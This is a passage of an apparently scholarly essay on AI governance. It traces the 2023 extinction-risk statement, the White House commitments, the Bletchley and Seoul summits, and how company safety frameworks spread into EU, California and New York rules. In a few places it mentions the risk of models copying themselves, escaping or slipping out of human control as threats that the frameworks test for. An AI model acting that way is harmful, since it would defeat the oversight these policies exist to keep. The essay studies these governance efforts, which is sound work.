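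Biddle and colleagues' account of where power comes from fits the interviews well. They list pressure from customers, the public and governments, and demands from people the company needs to keep. The lawyer who could overrule executives drew power from a government. The interviews fit less well with their view that an office needs power to be more than symbolic. Many of the staff in the interview studies worked in teams that the company could have closed without much disruption, and some of them changed products anyway. Biddle and colleagues concede that a powerless office might do some good, yet they still class it as symbolic. Their tests seem better suited to measuring whether good results will last, since changes that depend on one persuasive employee may end when that employee leaves.

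Google's advisory council clearly fails these tests. It passes the first question about values because it had published principles to work from, but it could only report on projects. It had no authority to turn the principles into requirements, and no project needed its approval. Its members brought useful expertise, but Google could have hired similar people, and four meetings a year would have been very few for a company with about 100,000 employees. Google carried on as before when it closed the council after nine days, but no organization comes to depend on a body that quickly. The case against the council rests on its design, which would have left it just as weak if it had lasted for years.

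DeepMind's board is harder to judge, because the tests give conflicting results. The refusal to name its members or confirm its meetings counts against it, at least from 2016, when Hassabis told reporters that the board was progressing very well. But if the founders controlled the board, as *1843* described, it might have had more real power than any other body of the period. The best evidence on this point is that DeepMind's managers later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, which they would have had little need for if the board had already given them a secure check on Google.

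## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Google's disputes over ethics mostly concerned harms that people could already document. In May 2023 the heads of three AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction, and five months later the British prime minister quoted it while announcing a government institute to test AI. This sequence alone does not show that the company signatures made extinction a subject for governments.

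Other events in those months could also have influenced officials. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, reported that it had more than 100 million users by January. Scientists with no company to promote also began to warn publicly about AI. The order of events and the wording officials chose help to separate these influences.

### From the pause letter to the Senate

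The first demand of the year came from outside the large companies. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2015 conference on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write common safety rules, and independent experts would check compliance.

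The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and added, "That point is now." Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Few people from the leading laboratories signed, and no laboratory paused. The letter cited the paper over which Timnit Gebru had left Google, but within days Gebru and three co-authors rejected the letter. They thought it dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected the people whom existing systems were already harming.

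Some politicians responded even without the companies. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, and asked for a summit of world leaders. On 29 March, while newspapers were reporting the letter, the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation that officials must have drafted before the letter appeared. It proposed a central body to watch for unlikely but very harmful events. One of its examples was "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", though this took up only half a sentence in a long document about encouraging innovation.

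At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Leaving a job is usually a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, though Hinton was 75 and gave his age as one of his reasons for leaving.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May and asked Congress to consider licences and compulsory tests for models above a capability threshold. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs. Altman talked about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, pointed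 out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without saying how. SecurityWeek reported that later in the hearing Altman proposed an agency that could block models able to copy themselves and escape.

When a senator read the head of the best-known AI company his own claim about extinction, the senator took it to be about employment. The claim had little cognitive legitimacy in that room. Regulation had much more, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties backed a federal AI agency.

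Eight days later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". The extinction risk statement that all three signed came out six days later.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Writing in the New York Times that day, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people had signed. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*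 also includes Microsoft's chief technology officer, the head of Google's centre for responsible AI, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a serving American congressman and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign, and CIO Dive found nobody among the signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

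Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, showed the sentence to a few eminent scientists, including Hinton, before it reached the companies. An executive who signed was therefore joining respected scientists, which is much more comfortable than vouching alone for an idea that colleagues might find absurd. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the industry worried in private, and that even other AI specialists wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

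The center's stated aim was "common knowledge", which in game theory means that everybody knows a thing and also knows that the others know it. Engineers who worry about extinction may all keep quiet because each assumes the others would laugh. A public list of names lets them speak up, even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the danger. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. For lay readers, the statement's credibility came mainly from the names and partly from the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers for which governments already had agencies and budgets.

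Hendrycks kept the text short to unite people who disagreed about the particular dangers and what to do about them. A list of 30 proposed measures, he told Roose, "dilutes the message". The pause letter came out the same spring, and Bengio signed both texts. The laboratories' chief executives signed the statement, which asked nothing of them, but not the letter, which called on laboratories to pause some of their work. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked that the one-sentence statement was hardly more nuanced but no longer called for a pause.

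The signatories could agree on the statement because it left out so much. It contains no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who put it at one in two could both sign honestly. It also gives no date and no account of how extinction would happen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates two routes that writers on the subject often run together. In one, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by making a deadly pathogen. In the other, AI systems pursue goals of their own that conflict with human survival. A signatory could accept the first route and think the second a fantasy. The statement also did not commit anybody to a policy. A "global priority" might mean a treaty or a modest research grant, and the signatories did not say whether their own companies should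 slow down.

### Commitments, a forum and a summit

On 21 July President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made a set of voluntary commitments. White House officials had negotiated the text with the companies after calling several chief executives to a meeting in early May. The companies promised to:

- test their models before release, using outside experts as well as staff, for help with biological and chemical weapons, for hacking ability, for the capacity to copy themselves and for bias;
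- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need in order to run the model;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
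- do research on the risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Most of the promises covered only future models more powerful than those already on sale, and the companies meant them to last until a law dealt with the same matters. There was no inspector and no penalty, except that American regulators can pursue a firm for deceiving consumers. The promises do not mention extinction, and a company could make all of them while rejecting the May statement. Meta and Amazon made them although their leaders had not signed that statement.

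The Alignment Research Center, an outside group of evaluators, had tested GPT-4 for self-copying before the model's release in March, and before Altman proposed a similar test to the Senate. The resemblance between his proposal and the government's test is therefore weak evidence that the companies supplied the government's list of dangers.

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, shared good practice and exchanges with governments. Only companies that built the most capable models could join. Pressure from the White House explains the forum's timing better than rivals copying each other does, because the commitments included a promise to set up or join such a body. By October the forum had a director and a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers, part of it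 from philanthropists. The fund was very small compared with what the forum's members spent on building models.

In his speech about extinction on 26 October, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme dangers, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. The signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and mentioned misuse and problems of control but not extinction. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed, again without legal force, that governments should help to test new models before release, and Bengio took on a report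 on the state of the science.

### The reasons officials gave

International officials also took up the warnings. In June, the UN secretary-general asked governments to take them seriously (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he called for a new UN body (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). In September, the president of the European Commission quoted the whole statement to the European Parliament and proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change (von der Leyen, 2023).

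The table sets out whom or what each official step invoked.

| Date | Step | Company leaders | Independent scientists | The technology itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Senate hearing | Altman testified and a senator quoted him | Marcus testified | ChatGPT, as the reason for public interest |
| 24 May | Sunak's meeting | Three chief executives took part | Not mentioned | "Fast-moving advances" |
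| 12 June | Guterres, press briefing | "The developers who designed it" | Not distinguished from the developers | Generative AI |
| 18 July | Guterres, Security Council | AI's "creators themselves" | Cited only on autonomous weapons | ChatGPT's 100 million users |
| 21 July | White House commitments | Made the promises, but not cited for a warning | Not cited | New, more powerful models |
| 13 September | von der Leyen's speech | "AI developers" | "Academics and experts" | Progress faster than developers expected |
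| 26 October | Sunak's speech | "The biggest developers" | "Leading AI experts" | Ever more computing power |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Responsible for safety, but not cited for a warning | Not cited | Rapid and uncertain change |

Sunak's speech is the best evidence that the signatures mattered. He conceded that some experts thought loss of control would never happen, but argued that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". That argument depends on the companies' warnings, because if only professors had warned of the risks, critics could easily have replied that the people who built the systems were not worried.

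The signatures can't have introduced the subject to the British government, which had included it in a white paper in March and put it on the agenda of a meeting on 24 May. At most, they made it respectable enough for a prime minister's speech. The companies also had some influence apart from the signatures, since their chief executives attended the May meeting.

It is also hard to separate the companies from the scientists. Guterres said the loudest alarm came from AI's developers, then called them "these scientists and experts". Von der Leyen grouped the two in one phrase. The statement encouraged this by listing chief executives and professors together. The companies added inside knowledge that most of the professors lacked, while most of the professors did not share the companies' financial interest, which made the warning more credible.

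Everything else seems to have depended on ChatGPT. The remark Blumenthal read out came from an essay Altman had published in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and no Senate committee summoned him over it at the time. Senator Josh Hawley told the hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Altman made much the same claim in 2015 and 2023, but by 2023 he also had a product that senators could try for themselves.

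Politicians' speeches show how they justify a decision, which may not be why they made it. Sunak also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and told the Royal Society that "the future of AI is safe AI". Heads of government quoted the extinction statement in speeches, which bind nobody, but the texts that countries and companies negotiated settled on misuse, security and "catastrophic" harm.

Some responses to the politicians' warnings were skeptical. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, published in The Spectator, Heale (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor, replied to the speech in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), cautioning that extrapolation is "a very inexact process". In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), the European industry association DIGITALEUROPE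 objected to a "pessimistic portrayal of AI". Its members include Google and Microsoft, whose executives had signed the sentence that von der Leyen quoted.

### Was it a distraction?

Many critics at the time objected more to the attention the risk was getting than to the claim that it existed. In June, a *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday fed a race between nations to build AI and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. Gebru called such talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems, such as biased outputs and loss of privacy. Some critics also suspected an attempt at regulatory capture.

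Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt this case as a formal argument to test it. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, puts executives in charge of the policy debate, and turns both discussion and legislation towards future risks. The second is that these effects draw attention away from harms that AI causes today. They found no evidence for the claim about hype. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and the worry about extinction may have grown out of the same boom. Even if the talk had attracted investment, some of that money could have gone to present problems. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but the point about ChatGPT holds regardless of the authors' motives.

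Their answer is less convincing about politicians, whose time really is limited. Britain held a summit that focused on the most capable future models and gave less attention to discrimination in existing systems. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, contested that choice while in London for the summit. She asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs would not find that "existential for her". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads this remark as a challenge to the summit's whole framing.

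The best reply to the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms is that the two concerns often need the same tools. Testing before release, public reports on a model's faults and access for outside researchers help catch both biased and dangerous systems, and both the White House commitments and the British institute covered bias. Guterres called for action on existential warnings and on online hatred in the same short speech. Hendrycks had also called for action on present harms, though only in the press release, not in the widely quoted sentence. Experiments could test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

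Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the statement, later made a subtler version of the objection in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). The paper reviewed 383 research papers on AI safety and found that much of the work concerned ordinary faults, such as models that fail on noisy data or that attackers can fool. It warned that presenting safety as mainly a matter of extinction may put off researchers who do this work and turn people who doubt the extinction claim against safety measures in general. The reply that people can address both present harms and extinction risk does not answer this warning, which could be true even if nobody neglected present harms.

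### Did it cost the signers anything?

Signing the statement didn't delay any product or bind any company, so an executive who didn't mean it could sign as easily as one who did. Roose noted that many of the people warning about the technology were "furiously racing" to build it. TIME observed that Altman was calling for global regulation while pushing back against the rules the European Union had proposed.

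The usual defence is that some signatories held the view before they had anything to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a long discussion of superintelligence from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei took part, when he had no job in technology. Altman's essay and the DeepMind founders' demand for an ethics board also predate any chatbot business. This makes it implausible that these people invented the worry in 2023 as publicity, but it does not show that they would give anything up for it, since people can sincerely fear something and still build it.

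Signing the statement also made it harder for the chief executives to argue later against outside inspection, because they had publicly put the risk from their products in the same class as nuclear weapons. In the October speech, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and added that many of the people working on AI would agree.

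## How company safety frameworks spread and entered the law

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to specific steps if its models became able to help cause a catastrophe and set out when it would stop training them. Its chief executive had signed the extinction statement four months earlier, but that statement committed its signatories to nothing. Within about eighteen months of the policy's publication, eleven other companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and by the end of 2025 the European Union, California and New York had all adopted rules that call for one.

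Publishing a framework is a stronger sign that a company believes in a risk than signing a statement about it, because the company says in advance when it would hold back a product, and outsiders can later check whether it did. How much the frameworks add to the case for catastrophic risk depends on why companies wrote them and how much they promised.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic (2023) modelled its safety framework loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. Unlike those organisms, the dangers Anthropic wanted rules for did not exist yet, and nobody knew what the next AI model would be able to do. Anthropic therefore tied its precautions to abilities. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have a certain safeguard in place before it goes further. Researchers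 call this an if-then commitment.

One threshold, which later editions of the policy call CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The commitment then works in four steps:

1. Anthropic works out with biosecurity experts how an attacker might use a model.
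2. It tests each new model for warning signs during training. The testers have to look for hidden ability too. Under the 2023 policy a model counted as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its training would make it so.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 applies. Security must be good enough that criminals are unlikely to steal the model's weights and that even a state could do so only at great expense. Before release, Anthropic must also have strong protections against misuse, and experts must try to break them.
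4. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic delays the release. If the missing safeguard is security against theft, it stops training.

The promise to stop gave the policy its force. Anthropic argued that a company bound by such a promise has a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because it can't build the next model until it does. It deliberately left the higher levels undefined and promised to define each one before training a model that would need the level below it.

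In May 2025 Anthropic put the Level 3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic (2026) reports that the rule had pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones, and that the cost was reasonable. It had much less success determining whether its models had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that a novice could use them to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

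Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes that this mostly did not happen. For biological weapons, the if-then commitment got Anthropic to act under uncertainty, which is to its credit, but did little to convince outsiders that the danger had arrived.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic had help designing the scheme. Its policy thanked ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4 for self-copying, and the center's founder, Paul Christiano, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that ARC Evals' own framework had "inspired our approach". ARC Evals, which soon became an independent non-profit called METR, published a general proposal for such policies later that month, according to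 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, each framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and to explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

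| Date | Step | Who was involved |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | ARC Evals (later METR) advises |
| Late September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its general proposal | Led by former OpenAI researchers |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in a trial version | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | |
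| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | British and South Korean governments |
| August 2024 | METR compares the detailed frameworks published so far and finds three | |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline falls at the Paris summit, and a wave of frameworks appears | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and others |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | |
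| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its policy, without its earlier promise to pause on its own | |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other eight signatories did not produce a comparable document. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing practices and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published nothing similar. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not signatories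 and had not published frameworks.

### The duty to publish

The EU's AI Act puts obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. A company can show that it meets these obligations by signing the code of practice. It must then give the AI Office a safety framework that satisfies a list of criteria. For example, the framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must reassess the framework at least once a year and send the AI Office any update within five business days.

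California's SB 53 largely lets companies decide what their safety frameworks say. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a safety protocol and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

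CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared six state bills, the European code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period up to June 2026. Four duties appeared in all nine: to keep a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to reduce them. Provisions that went well beyond what companies already did tended to drop out. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it, and none of the newer bills has that requirement. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation at some stage, but legislators removed the requirement from both before the governors signed them. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which CSIS lists as approved in 2026.

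Legislators therefore mostly turned an existing company practice into an obligation. Anthropic considers this a success, writing that encouraging such rules was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". The legislation also added considerable legitimacy to the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, a senator had mistaken a reference to this danger for a remark about jobs, but now it had a statutory definition in California, where most of the leading developers are based.

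The Californian approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, or more vaguely, because the state can fine them for breaking their own promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which has the best available data on revisions, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Among the existing commitments that changed in substance, about three quarters became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not measure how much the frameworks weakened overall.

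Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned of the changes from the company's own account of the revision. Under a strict standard, which requires the account to make clear what changed and in which direction, 64 per cent of the changes failed. Under a lenient standard that accepts a vague mention, 30 per cent failed. Weakenings failed the strict standard more often than strengthenings, at 70 per cent against 52 per cent. Zhu reads the difference as a sign of decoupling, since a company keeping up appearances would say less about what it loosens. Another explanation may be that the people who write the accounts are proud of what they have added. One reason for caution is that Zhu relied on Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently.

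California's SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change within thirty days, and the European code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of the commitments that changed. Zhu found that 67 per cent of changes were unannounced after SB 53 took effect, compared with 60 per cent before, although the comparison rests on eight revisions. The share that weakened a commitment was also similar, at 72 per cent after and 78 per cent before, so there is no sign yet that fear of fines has led companies to weaken their commitments faster. Anthropic has dealt with the legal duties partly by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which leaves its better-known policy voluntary.

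### Pressure, copying or a shared profession

The dates and the people involved help separate DiMaggio and Powell's three routes to similarity. Frameworks cluster around official deadlines, as they should if outside pressure mattered. In August 2024, eleven months after Anthropic's policy, METR could find only three detailed examples. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio took on after the Bletchley summit, counted at least twelve by November 2025, more than half of them announced that year. xAI dated its first draft 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Seven companies are unlikely to have independently reached the same view of catastrophic risk within weeks of a deadline they had accepted.

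The pressure was weak, though, and nothing happened to the signatories that published no framework. The laws can't explain why companies first adopted frameworks, since all twelve were public before California's governor signed SB 53, although firms could see the European code coming. Zhu still counted twelve in 2026. The laws can, however, explain why a company would now find it hard to drop its framework altogether.

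OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best candidates for having copied Anthropic, because they published their frameworks before the Seoul commitments existed. Anthropic says both followed it by adopting similar frameworks within a few months, but it has an obvious interest in that account, and Google DeepMind took eight months. The wording offers mixed evidence of copying. The companies use different terms, such as Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", but their thresholds are much alike. For biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and that of G42, an Emirati company, to someone with "only introductory biology experience".

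Companies that consulted the same experts would also arrive at similar thresholds without copying each other. There is good evidence of a small professional circle. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had both worked at OpenAI before they helped to shape Anthropic's policy. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Christiano became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. SaferAI, a French non-profit, helped to write G42's framework and published the leading assessment of all twelve frameworks. Several people from SaferAI also co-wrote a comparison of the frameworks with international standards.

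The norms that company safety frameworks share most likely came from AI safety researchers, since professional risk managers would probably have written something different. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by twenty-three authors from universities, non-profits and standards bodies, compares five frameworks with the general risk management standards that engineers use in fields such as medical devices. Those standards treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and they expect an organization to justify the limits it sets. The frameworks often leave both matters implicit, but they are more specific about dangerous capabilities and when to test for them.

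The three routes can't be fully separated, because by 2024 they had merged. The Seoul text calls for thresholds, safeguards and a refusal to deploy when the safeguards fall short, the design that ARC Evals and Anthropic had worked out the year before. A company that published in February 2025 was therefore meeting a government deadline by adopting a template that came from a profession and that a rival had tried first.

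It is unclear whether the first companies to publish frameworks after Anthropic were copying it. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, which is consistent with copying. But the British government had been urging companies to adopt "responsible capability scaling" before the Bletchley summit, as a reply by Anthropic shows, and former OpenAI employees were promoting the idea from outside. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement, when the companies must already have known what the announcement would contain. Only internal documents, or testimony from the people who drafted the frameworks, could show which influence mattered most.

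Anthropic's policy and the two that followed it are some evidence of what those companies believed, since their founders had voiced worry about the danger for years. Most of the frameworks that arrived in 2025 are better evidence that the British and South Korean governments took the claim seriously than that the companies did, so the twelve frameworks are not twelve separate judgements of the danger.

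### Similar outlines, uneven promises

Companies agreed most on the least demanding commitments. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks provide for some protection against misuse of a released model, some form of accountability and some procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to test for a model's full abilities. Without such testing, a company may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

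In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework received between 0 per cent, if it did not mention the matter, and 100 per cent, and a firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored the fourth, and two others reviewed every mark.

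A company's overall score is the weighted average of its marks:

score of a company = sum over all criteria of (weight of the criterion × the company's mark on it)

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, followed by G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues then calculated what a company would score if it took over the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. They call this the peer ceiling:

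peer ceiling = sum over all criteria of (weight of the criterion × the highest mark any company received on it)

The ceiling, which combines the best score on each criterion, came to 54 per cent. For example, if two criteria have equal weight, and one company gets 90 on audits and 10 on thresholds while another gets 10 and 90, each averages 50 but the ceiling is 90. If all the frameworks were identical, the ceiling would equal everyone's score. The gap between 18 and 54 therefore shows that the companies have strengths in different places and have not adopted one another's best commitments. Their frameworks have converged on a common outline, but much less on its demanding parts.

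The figure also weakens the common excuse that a safeguard is impractical or premature, since a competitor has already promised it in public. This applies most clearly to governance, where the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20. Banks ordinarily have board risk committees, internal auditors and a senior officer responsible for risk, yet the AI companies' median mark for having such an officer was zero. The ceiling is only 39 per cent in risk analysis, where companies have little to borrow because nobody has published a good way to say how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, or to show that a given safeguard keeps a model below that level.

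A hypothetical company that combined the best provisions from every framework would score 54 per cent, well short of the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues describe as an aspiration and not a minimum. A real company might not be able to reach even that score. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and a firm that is unlikely to train a dangerous model soon can promise annual external audits at little risk to itself. Taking the highest of twelve marks also tends to select those that the scorers gave too generously. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped to write the framework that came third. They graded what companies wrote, so a company with sound practices but a thin document would do badly. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

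### What "safety" came to cover

The promises that companies made at the White House in July 2023 covered bias and privacy as well as biological weapons and self-copying models. Two months later Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a model directly causes harm on the scale of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage." It said it addressed misinformation, bias and toxic output in other work. Other companies adopted this limit along with the policy's design. The most common threats across the twelve frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and only Cohere and NVIDIA include unlawful discrimination. Cohere also declined to cover nuclear weapons or self-copying models because it considered research on their likelihood immature. It came last in the assessment, probably in part because the criteria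 were designed with catastrophic risks in mind.

American legislators followed the narrower meaning but set a much lower threshold. According to CSIS, the current state bills define a catastrophe as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so it keeps more of the broad 2023 meaning than the California and New York bills do.

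People who feared extinction in 2023 often had in mind AI systems that escape human control, but many of the frameworks deal mainly with people who misuse a model. In 2025, Meta's and G42's frameworks covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Where companies did address loss of control, their plans were thin, and the median mark for safeguards against it was 6 per cent. Some companies have expanded their frameworks. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 includes harmful manipulation and models whose aims conflict with their instructions. Meta revised its framework in 2026, adding 57 commitments by Zhu's count. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) records that Meta now calls the document its Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

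The baseline for measuring a model's danger also changed. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left out other companies' models. It reasoned that including them would let each developer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Later frameworks did take other companies' models into account. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows it to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed the same threshold without such safeguards, provided that Anthropic said so and pressed the US government to act.

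One argument for judging a model against those already on sale is that if a dangerous model is already available, one company's restraint may protect nobody and make that company fall behind. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could penalise careful companies. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard lowers the standard for all of them, and a model can count as safe enough because other models have already made the world more dangerous.

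Frameworks are a small part of what companies write about safety. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a paper for CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", reviewed the top 25 results and coded the texts for subject and rhetoric. Most of the documents were blog posts and opinion pieces.

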